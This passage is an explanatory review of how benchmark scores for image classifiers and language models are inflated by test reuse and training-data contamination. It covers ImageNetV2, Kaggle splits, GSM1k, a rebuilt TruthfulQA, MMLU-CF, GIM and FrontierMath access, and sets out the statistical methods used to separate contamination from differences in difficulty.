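The adaptivity gap is the inflation caused by adapting models to the old test images. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images. One model's scores on the old and new images are not enough to separate the two gaps, but the slopes suggested that the distribution gap was the main cause of the difference in scores.

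On CIFAR-10, the researchers had trouble finding how the new images differed from the originals. Adjusting one model's settings to suit the new images raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points. Adding half the new images to its training data barely changed its accuracy on the other half.

ImageNet offered a better clue. The researchers assembled two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, using clearer pictures. Against the original benchmark, average accuracy changed as follows:

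| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| To match the original images (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between them. Small decisions about which photographs to include could therefore account for the whole fall. This was puzzling, though, because ImageNetV2 appeared to match the original in how often workers selected its images, at 73% of the time compared with 71% for the original.

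*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the match was not as close as it looked. It gives the example of two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that happened to land heads each time. These now have the same record as the rigged coins, but if they are flipped again, only about half will land heads.

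The Flickr photographs were like the fair coins. Most were less clear than ImageNet's, which had already been selected. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so some mediocre ones got high marks by luck and entered the new test as matches for pictures that really were clear. The workers' errors averaged out to zero, but choosing images by their judgements favoured images they had rated too highly.

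To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image from both sets to 40 new workers, who selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the researchers had screened the workers more strictly. The new images had appeared slightly clearer than the originals in the earlier measurement, but now appeared noticeably less clear.

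The researchers then estimated how models would have scored if the two sets had been equally clear. Simply reweighting the new images by the 40 workers' judgements was not enough, since those judgements were noisy too, so the team also tried two ways of correcting for the remaining noise:

| Method | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---:|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the new judgements | 5.7 points |
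| Reweighting, with a standard correction for noise (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| Full statistical model of the noise | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

About 70% of the fall thus came from the accidental selection of harder images. The full model also lowered the slope of the line from 1.13 (± 0.05) to 1.01 (± 0.09), so gains on the old test still carried over in full but no longer appeared larger on the new one. The corrected estimate of the inflated share is −1%, with a range from about −10% to 8%. Treating the original gap in score levels as inflation would have been a serious error, but the conclusion about gains held after the correction.

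The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, from other differences between the images, or from noise that the statistical model left out, such as some workers selecting more images than others regardless of what the pictures show. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that if overfitting had raised every model's score by the same amount, the slope in the comparison of gains would not show it. To detect such a uniform increase, researchers would need old and new questions drawn at random from a single pool.

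### Kaggle, MNIST and SQuAD

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, already had such data. It divides each competition's test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants submit answers for the whole set but see only their public scores until the competition ends. A random split should leave both parts about equally hard, so a public score well above the private one suggests overfitting.

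*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 scored by accuracy, the average differences between public and private scores clustered around zero, mostly within two points. The five competitions with larger gaps all had unusual test sets. One had a split that was not properly randomized, three had a public or private part with about 200 examples or fewer, and one used recordings from only seven people.

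Overfitting should be worst among the leading entries, which had adapted most to the public scores. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, the top 10% of entries did show larger gaps than chance would usually produce, but the gaps were at most about one point. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

Changes in rank can look more alarming than changes in score, because when many entrants have almost the same score, differences of a fraction of a point can move them many places without any overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, notes that the leader on the public ranking could in theory finish last on the private one.

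In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 unreleased test digits from MNIST, a 1990s benchmark of handwritten digits. They found that error rates were slightly off but the ranking of models remained broadly reliable after 25 years of use. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) extended the approach to language with new tests for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark based on Wikipedia. Models showed no evidence of overfitting on new Wikipedia questions, but some did much worse on text from Reddit and Amazon reviews, where human scores fell by only about three points.

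### Why so little overfitting appeared

These results surprised many researchers, because theory allowed for much more overfitting. Suppose developers build k models without seeing any test results, then score them all on n randomly chosen questions. With probability at least 1 − d, every model's score is within

√(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

of its true accuracy, the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of such questions. For 1,000 models, 10,000 questions and d = 0.05, this comes to about 2.3 percentage points. The number of models matters little because it appears inside a logarithm. For one model the figure would be 1.4 points, and for a million models about 3.

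The guarantee fails once developers use earlier scores to design later models. For example, 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions will each score close to 50%. Someone who sees only these scores, not the correct answers, can keep the 500 sets that scored best and answer each question by majority vote. The combined answers will score about 57% on the test, but the same method will still score only 50% on new questions.

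In general, when k models are tested on the same n questions, feedback can inflate scores by on the order of √(k/n), which is roughly 30 points for 1,000 models and 10,000 questions. A developer could avoid this by using a new test for each model, as *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains, but 1,000 tests of this size would take 10 million questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a method that makes a test safer to reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Related methods add random noise to the reported scores.

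Ordinary researchers don't combine random guesses, and several features of their work seem to have kept them well below the theoretical limit. One is that their models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. A set of test images that is easy for one model therefore tends to be easy for the others, so a thousand similar models provide far fewer chances for a lucky score than a thousand unrelated ones. Mania and colleagues calculated that this similarity at least quadruples the number of models that researchers can safely test on ImageNet when earlier scores don't influence later models.

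Researchers also use only part of the available feedback. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Research communities may do something similar informally by building on the current best model and ignoring failed attempts. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having more possible answers also reduces overfitting. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random guess is almost always wrong and its score reveals little about the right answer. The evidence does not show which of these explanations matters most, and they may all contribute.

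### From photographs to web text

Another possible explanation, from Recht and colleagues, is that developers trained their models in standard ways on a fixed set of images. This limited the range of models they could produce. It also meant that information about the test reached the models mainly through scores, which contain very little of it. Accuracy on 10,000 questions can take only 10,001 values, so a score holds about 13 bits of information, or 13 yes-or-no answers. An answer key for 10,000 four-option multiple-choice questions contains 20,000 bits.

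Contamination lets a language model learn a benchmark's answers directly from web text, and the similarity of models and the restraint of researchers offer little protection against it. Recht and colleagues found a small example of this problem in CIFAR-10, where about 800 of the 10,000 test images had near-copies elsewhere in the dataset. Most classifiers got 99% to 100% of these images right. This affected the overall score by at most one point because the copies made up only 8% of the test, but web text could include a whole benchmark.

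Scores on language benchmarks may also reveal more about the test set than scores on image benchmarks do. Many language benchmarks combine results from several tasks, and developers learn more from seeing each result than from seeing only the average. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the number of test questions needed to guarantee reliable scores can grow exponentially with the number of separate criteria, even if developers ask only for the best result so far. The reassuring results from image benchmarks therefore could not establish that language benchmarks were reliable too, and researchers repeated the experiment with rebuilt language tests such as GSM1k, a new set of mathematical word problems.

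## Language models: rebuilt copies of public benchmarks

The best-known rebuilt benchmark for language models is GSM1k, a newly written copy of GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 set of mathematical word problems. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, commissioned GSM1k to find out whether models were repeating answers from the web. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, gave both tests to 63 models.

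### How Scale AI copied GSM8K

Scale AI paid annotators in the United States $20 to $25 an hour to write the problems without help from chatbots. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote an original one of about the same difficulty, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One of the results asks how many weeks Marge must work to buy a $3,600 car if she earns $15 an hour and works 30 hours a week. (The answer is eight.)

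The researchers used the number of calculation steps in a solution as a rough measure of difficulty, and asked for problems with the same mix of step counts as GSM8K. The new problems' answers came out slightly larger than GSM8K's, and models tend to do worse with large numbers, so the researchers finished by discarding problems until the answer sizes also matched.

Before the final matching, every problem went through three reviews. Trusted annotators checked it for errors, then other annotators solved it without seeing the intended answer, and Scale AI dropped it if the two answers differed. A separate team audited the remaining problems. Errors in the answer key would lower every model's score on the new test and make scores on the old one look inflated. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems, of which 1,419 remained after the second solution, 1,375 after the audit and 1,205 after the final matching.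 The project cost about $180,000.

### Was the copy as hard as the original?

The researchers showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for picking out the GSM1k problem. They picked correctly in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from 20% about one time in nine, so there is little evidence that people could tell the problems apart.

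Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems were no harder and perhaps slightly easier. But results varied by about one problem from person to person, so a group of 14 could easily miss a small difference in difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8K. Each model scored about the same on both tests, but GPT-2 scored only 0.9% on GSM8K and 0.7% on GSM1k. A model that can solve almost nothing will score the same on an easy test and a hard one. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) compare this to giving an elementary school pupil two mathematics tests, one covering every school grade and the other mixing work up to eighth grade with university problems. The pupil may get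 the same mark on both, although the tests are quite different.

Strong models provide better evidence that GSM1k is not much harder than GSM8K. Several, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, scored a point or two higher on GSM1k. They serve as reference models, which are other models scored on both tests to show how the two scores normally relate. If GSM1k were much harder, they should have lost points too, unless they were so capable that the extra difficulty did not affect them.

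Haimes and colleagues were less satisfied with the match between GSM1k and GSM8K, because a trained classifier could tell 50 published GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues later corrected their list of 50 problems because it had included some from an unfinished version of GSM1k, so the comparison may have used problems that are not in the final test. A difference in style also doesn't necessarily make problems harder.

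### Which models lost points

All the models received the same prompt, which included five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. A program took the last number in each response as the answer. The final column of the table shows the level gap with a different prompt, which used worked examples from outside GSM8K and phrased the answer differently.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Level gap | Level gap, other prompt |
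|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 points | 5.8 points |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 points | −1.7 points |
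| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 points | −0.6 points |

The largest drop was 8 points. For a model that gets about 80% right, chance alone can produce a gap of roughly 3 points in either direction. With the standard prompt, 17 of the 63 models lost more than chance would readily explain, and two gained more than chance would readily explain.

Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K in almost every size and version. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same tendency to a lesser extent. Repeated drops within a family are harder to attribute to chance than a single drop, especially when other families show none on the same tests.

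Even the worst-affected models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but it still solved half of them. That is about as many as Llama 2 70B solved, though Llama 2 70B has more than 25 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

The gaps for individual models depend heavily on the evaluation setup. With the standard prompt, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k. With the other prompt, it scored 76.0% and 69.6%, so a 3-point gain on GSM1k became a 6-point drop. Zhang and colleagues found that even using different worked examples changed the results considerably, although the broad pattern by model family held.

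Automatic scoring also distorted the results, marking some of Claude 3 Opus's correct answers wrong because the model kept writing after giving them. When people read the responses instead, its scores rose to 95.5% on GSM8K and 95.2% on GSM1k. The error had affected both tests about equally, so the gap between them remained close to zero.

Older accounts of the study report drops of up to 13 points. That figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, and Scale AI's online summary still gives it.

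### How much was memorisation?

If models had memorised GSM8K, they should find its text unusually predictable. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the probability that a model assigns to each successive piece of text, given everything before it:

average log-likelihood = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th piece of text and c is the number of characters. Normalizing by c makes long and short questions comparable. A higher value means the model would be more likely to generate the question.

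Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps. The abstract gives a Spearman r² of 0.36 for this link, which would mean that the models' ranking on one measure accounts for 36% of the variation in their ranking on the other. But in the body of the paper, Zhang and colleagues give 0.36 as the correlation itself, which would make r² about 0.13. The smaller figure looks more plausible because they report a 3% probability of seeing so strong a link by chance, and with dozens of models that probability would be far lower if r² were 0.36.

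On either reading, much of the variation has some other cause, and results from a few models show what it might be. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, but GSM8K's text was relatively unpredictable to it. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that Math-Shepherd got information about how to solve GSM8K problems through this grader, without seeing the problems themselves. The text was predictable to the Llemma models, and their public training data contained a few GSM8K examples, but they had almost no gap, so a little contamination evidently need not raise a score much.

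Two later papers urge caution about the cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, treats this as a reason to worry about exposure to GSM8K but notes that the evidence does not rule out other explanations. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists some of these, including a hidden difference in difficulty and overfitting to the surface style of GSM8K. It proposes testing whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart using superficial features alone. Accuracy near 50% would be independent evidence that Scale AI's matching worked.

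### Why the leading models had no gap

Zhang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the best models of 2024 did equally well on both tests. The models' developers may have been more careful to keep GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been trained on it but become so good at arithmetic that they could solve new problems anyway.

They lean toward the second view because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Llama 3 fits this view too, since the 8-billion-parameter version lost 5 or 6 points and the 70-billion-parameter version lost only about 1.

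A simple calculation shows why a stronger model would have a smaller gap even with the same contamination. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the problems unaided, and has also memorised the answers to a share m of the published ones, regardless of their difficulty. Memorisation helps only where the model would otherwise have failed, so

level gap = m × (1 − p)

If m is 20%, a model that can solve half the problems gains 10 points, but one that can solve 95% gains only 1 point.

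Mistral's mid-sized model scored 79.0% on GSM8K and 75.5% on GSM1k, which in this calculation implies that it had memorised about 14% of the answers. If Mistral Large had memorised the same share, its gap would have been about 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance on tests of this size. Mistral Large's lack of a gap therefore fits the view that strong models benefit less from contamination, but it does not show that the model's training data was clean.

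### Release and saturation

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, apart from the 50 examples. To test closed models, they had to send the problems to the companies that run those models, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. They promised to publish everything in June 2025, or earlier if three open-source models from different lineages reached 95% on GSM1k.

Scale AI did publish the test. Its *gsm1k* page on the sharing site Hugging Face lists a file uploaded around March 2025 but does not give the date the dataset became public. The company probably kept its promise, but the upload alone does not prove it.

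By then GSM1k was nearly too easy to be useful. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, ranked models by their GSM1k scores, with people checking the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.6%, and the top six models were within 2 points of one another. At 95% accuracy, chance can produce a gap of up to about 1.7 points between a model's scores on the two tests, which is more than the 1-point boost in the example above. Today's leading models could have memorised a large part of GSM8K without showing a detectable gap.

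Smaller models can still score lower on a rebuilt copy than on the original benchmark. In *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers noticed that the general-purpose SDAR-Chat models sometimes beat their own specialised reasoning models on GSM8K. They suspected contamination and tested the chat models on GSM1k, where scores were 2 to 7 points lower. SDAR-4B-Chat, for example, scored 86.1% on GSM8K and 82.6% on GSM1k.

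The researchers assumed that GSM1k could not appear in any training data. This becomes harder to guarantee with each model trained after the test's release. If a model was trained on both tests, the gap between its scores will understate its inflation.

### A stricter standard for matching

Haimes and colleagues at Apart Research wanted stronger evidence that a rebuilt test matched its original. They chose TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models repeat popular falsehoods. A typical question of this kind asks how to remove skunk smell and lists a tomato juice bath as a possible answer.

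Haimes and colleagues could copy only part of TruthfulQA. Its makers had written a large set of questions and discarded those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. Haimes and colleagues therefore used questions that had not gone through this filter, and released a copy of one of the benchmark's categories, Misconceptions.

They wrote the new questions by hand, modelling each on a randomly chosen original. They advise copying even incidental patterns, such as TruthfulQA's frequent mentions of the United States and its use of "I have no comment" as the correct answer whenever that option appears. If the original contains mistakes, the copy should contain similar ones.

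The new set then had to pass four tests:

| What the researchers compared | Result | What a perfect match would give |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of three models from before TruthfulQA | Differences of 1.2 to 3.3 points, with margins of error of 2.8 to 8.0 | No difference beyond chance |
| Similarity of meaning within each set, measured by a language model | p-values of 6.7% and 93.5% | p-values above 5% |
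| A classifier's ability to tell old from new | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People's ability to pick the new question out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |

The older models were weak, so the researchers added example questions, changed the prompt and sometimes accepted more than one answer. This partly addresses the problem that a difference in difficulty is hard to see when a model can answer almost none of the questions.

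The two sets could pass these tests and still differ in difficulty. A small sample can fail to reveal a real difference, and the margins of error for two of the three older models were 7 or 8 points. Haimes and colleagues also revised their questions repeatedly, using tools closely related to the tests, until the set passed. This is a mild form of the overfitting they were trying to detect, since questions rewritten to pass a particular classifier may still differ from the originals in ways it does not detect. The new ImageNet pictures had a similar flaw, because they matched the originals on a noisy measure of clarity but were less clear.

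Even so, some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 lost 11.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. On a poster about the project, Haimes and colleagues single out GPT-4 and Google's Gemma 1.1 for their large gaps.

GPT-4 had done slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8K, so its loss on the rebuilt TruthfulQA needs explaining. Memorised answers help more on TruthfulQA than on GSM8K, because a model that has learned to add and multiply can solve problems it has never seen, while knowing the truth about skunks doesn't help it answer a question about brain plasticity. GPT-4's loss is also evidence against the idea that leading developers kept benchmarks out of their training data, although OpenAI may have been more careful with one benchmark than the other.

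Haimes and colleagues found that some models did better on the public questions than on closely matched new ones. Their conclusion that developers will game evaluations unless someone checks goes further than this result supports, because a developer who trained on a huge collection of web text without checking it for TruthfulQA could get the same result as one who trained on the benchmark deliberately.

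Another limitation is that parts of the copy appeared online in January 2024, so the researchers vouch for it only with models whose training data ends before then.

### When the new test is meant to be harder

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-CF* to replace MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of college-level questions. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the new test. The researchers deliberately made the new questions harder, so the 14.6-point drop can't be attributed to inflation alone.

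The researchers began with 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites. Cleaning left 1.66 million, and GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each from 0 to 9. Nearly a third of MMLU's questions had scored below 4, so the researchers drew a harder sample, centred on 6. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude then checked the sample for errors and harmful content, leaving 20,000 questions.

Because these questions came from the web, models might already have seen them. The researchers reworded each one, shuffled its answers and, about half the time, replaced one answer with "None of the other choices". These changes make it harder to recall a memorised answer, but they may also make the question harder for a model that has never seen it. All the models in the main comparison lost at least 11 points, but the scores alone don't show how much of that drop came from contamination rather than harder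 questions.

New editions of human exams can also differ in difficulty from earlier ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) did much worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition. The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting, but also described the 2025 edition as more challenging.

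MMLU-CF is better suited to detecting future contamination. Zhao and colleagues divided its questions into two sets of 10,000 with similar subjects and difficulty, then published one and kept the other secret. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both, and the other models in the main comparison had scores that differed by at most about 1 point between the sets. If models later score higher on the public set, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

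### Practice on similar questions

Rebuilt benchmarks can show that a model depends on the published questions, but practice on similar questions raises scores on both the original and the rebuilt test, so it may leave no gap between them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced a 19-point lead on GSM8K to such practice. Most of that lead would probably have appeared on GSM1k, the rebuilt copy, and so would have looked real.

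How much of the advantage carries over depends on how closely the practice material follows the benchmark. Math-Shepherd still had a 7-point gap, perhaps because its training reflected particular GSM8K solutions rather than word problems in general. In the 1991 school study, by contrast, the students' advantage carried over to the parallel form.

### From levels to gains

The results from GSM1k, TruthfulQA and MMLU-CF are level gaps. They cannot show how much of the progress from one model to the next was real, because an older model's score may have been just as inflated as a newer one's.

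On MMLU-CF, a model's level gap can be much larger than the gain gap between two models. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, scores rose by 16.6 points on MMLU and 15.2 on MMLU-CF. The gain gap is 1.4 points, or 8% of the headline gain, while GPT-4o's level gap is more than ten times as large. From Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, however, scores rose by 4.3 points on MMLU and fell by 0.1 on MMLU-CF.

Taken at face value, the numbers imply that all of Llama's gain was inflated. But the same numbers could appear without any inflation if the two MMLU scores came from different prompts, or if the newer model improved mainly on the easier kinds of question that MMLU-CF leaves out.

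## Private questions and newly written questions

Rebuilding a benchmark takes a lot of work, and the copy may be harder than the original. Benchmark makers can avoid this by writing extra questions at the start and keeping them secret, as Zhao and colleagues did with half of MMLU-CF. If they divide the questions at random, as Kaggle does, a model that does much better on the public part than on the private part has probably learned something from the published questions.

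Other audits use questions written after the model's training data cutoff, so the model cannot have memorised them. Evaluators can take these questions from new competitions or write a new benchmark from scratch. However, new questions are harder than old ones to match in difficulty to an existing test.

### GIM: a baseline before publication

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) introduced a benchmark from Meta with 615 public questions and 205 private ones. The questions require ordinary knowledge and careful reasoning. In one, a historian presents a letter dated October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, and ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the right answer is that the meeting probably never happened. Each question took about 11 hours to write and check, so the private split took more than 2,000 hours.

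The researchers tested 22 models, many of them at several settings for how long the model reasons before answering. This gave 47 configurations. They estimated each one's ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows for the difficulty of each question. In simplified form, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (θ − b) + γ + error

where p is the score on a question, from 0 to 1, and θ is the configuration's ability. The question has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Language models graded the answers, and γ is the grader's leniency. Ability comes out in units called logits. For a question with a discrimination of 1 and a score near 50%, a difference of 0.13 logits is worth about 3 percentage points.

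Models' abilities on the public and private questions had a correlation of about 0.97. The median difference was 0.13 logits, on a leaderboard that spans about 3 logits. No model had the consistent advantage on public questions that contamination would produce.

No model could have seen any of the 820 questions in training, because the researchers kept them private until they had tested the models. The result is therefore useful as a baseline for how far scores on the two parts differ when no model has seen either. It is not evidence that developers keep benchmarks out of their training data.

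For about one configuration in twenty, the gap was 0.45 logits or more, at least half of what the most responsive models gained by moving from a low reasoning setting to a high one. Patel and colleagues plan to review any future model whose gap exceeds twice its standard error. Most abilities on the leaderboard have a margin of error of about ±0.05 logits. If public and private questions are equally informative, the threshold for a review would be about 0.12 logits. This is just below the median gap, so the rule would flag roughly half of the configurations in the study, none of which had seen the questions. A threshold based on the observed gaps would raise fewer false alarms but miss smaller amounts of contamination.

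The comparison also cannot reveal inflation that all the models share. The researchers estimated the difficulty of each question from these same models' scores, so if every model had memorised the public questions, the difficulty estimates for those questions would have been too low. Evaluators can avoid this problem for later models by keeping the 2026 estimates fixed and checking whether new models as a group do disproportionately well on the public part.

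### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

One developer has had access to most of the questions in FrontierMath, and the evaluators know which ones those are. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, created the benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate problems to research questions a new doctoral student might meet. Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks.

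OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Many of the mathematicians did not know this when they contributed. In the discussion of an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch AI employee defended the arrangement by noting that OpenAI staff had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out" and that AI companies benefit from having uncontaminated tests. Companies do have that incentive to keep the test uncontaminated, but they also benefit from high scores.

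Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* sets out who had access to what in the benchmark's first version, leaving aside 12 sample problems that anyone can read:

| | Problems | OpenAI has problem and solution | OpenAI has problem only | Epoch AI withholds both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

The protection is weaker in Tiers 1 to 3, where OpenAI has every problem and could work out the solutions it doesn't have or train on similar problems. In Tier 4, OpenAI has neither the problems nor the solutions for the held-out part, but every test of an OpenAI model sends those problems to the company's servers.

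Epoch AI has published separate scores for three OpenAI models. The scores for the two older models come from its *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 Pro, two attempts combined | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
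| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch AI found no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro had overfit.

The held-out problems may be easier. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. If the held-out problems are easier, a modest amount of inflation on the other 28 could go unnoticed. Google's or Anthropic's models could serve as reference models, because those companies had access to neither part. Separate scores for these models on the two parts could show how much easier the held-out problems are.

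In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on held-out problems. Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant either. But with only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error is about 15 points each way, so the true difference could be zero or more than 20 points. The Tier 1–3 scores therefore don't establish whether OpenAI's access to the solutions inflated the model's score.

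Inflation is even harder to measure in score gains. From GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 scores rose by 7 points (two problems) on the problems OpenAI had seen and by 5 points (one problem) on the held-out ones. The estimated inflated share of the gain is therefore 30%, but with one more held-out problem solved, the held-out gain would have been 10 points and the inflated share −40%.

An advantage of a private split over most other audits is that each model takes both parts in the same run, with the same tools and limits. A change of harness therefore cannot create a gap between the parts unless it favours one part's problems. Comparisons with a developer's own results lack this protection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI's tests of its o3 models may have used better tools, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

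### Correct answers by unintended routes

GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. In Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Earlier models had solved two problems written by the mathematician Jay Pantone. Their solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts that he had not intended.

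Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, and finding the right one is a useful research skill. But a FrontierMath score, read as a measure of original mathematical reasoning, would overstate these models' ability. Comparing scores on the public and private parts cannot correct for this, because held-out problems can have shortcuts just as easily as problems OpenAI has seen.

The benchmark also had errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes a corrected version released in June 2026. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Incorrect answer keys lower scores, so if errors were more common in one part of the benchmark than the other, they could have created or hidden a difference between the two. All the separate scores above come from the uncorrected version.

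### After Tier 4 was saturated

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that this means every problem has been solved by at least one model. Pantone wrote this last problem too, and this time he found the model's solution close to his own.

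GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version. Even without a separate score for the held-out part, this shows that the model solved nearly all the remaining problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. If all seven deleted problems came from the held-out part, 13 of its original 20 remain. Even if the model's only failure was among those 13, it solved 12 of them, or 92%.

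The high score also makes the comparison useless for detecting contamination in GPT-6 Astra, because a model that can solve almost everything unaided gains almost nothing from memorised solutions. The same is true of the strongest models on GSM8K. Weaker models could still show a gap, so running several older ones on the corrected problems, including some from companies without access, would help settle whether the held-out part was easier all along.

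### Questions newer than the training data

Another way to find questions outside a model's training data is to sort them by date. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one was published. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff.

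Jain and colleagues found that one of DeepSeek's coding models scored much lower on LeetCode problems published from about September 2023, around the time the model was released, than on earlier ones. Its scores on problems from the other sites were steadier, and several other companies' models had no comparable drop over the same months. Harder problems would have lowered those models' scores too, so contamination is the more likely explanation.

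Without such comparisons, a drop in scores is hard to interpret, because question difficulty can change between periods. LiveBench, another regularly updated benchmark, has introduced harder versions of its tasks over time, so a model may score lower on the latest questions only because they are harder.

Reference models can help to separate the two explanations. The calculation is

excess drop = (model's score before − after) − (reference model's score before − after)

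where "before" and "after" refer to questions from either side of the date when the tested model's training data ends. Suppose a model scores 70% on the older questions and 50% on the newer ones. A reference model whose training data ends before either batch scores 60% and 48%. Its 12-point drop reflects the change in difficulty, which leaves an excess drop of 8 points for the first model. This works only if harder questions cost both models about the same number of points.

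In 2025, researchers at MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, compared models' results on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 with those of human contestants. Most models did better on the older contest than the human results predicted, which the researchers took as a strong sign of contamination. This is better evidence than a fall in scores alone, although people and models don't always find the same problems hard.

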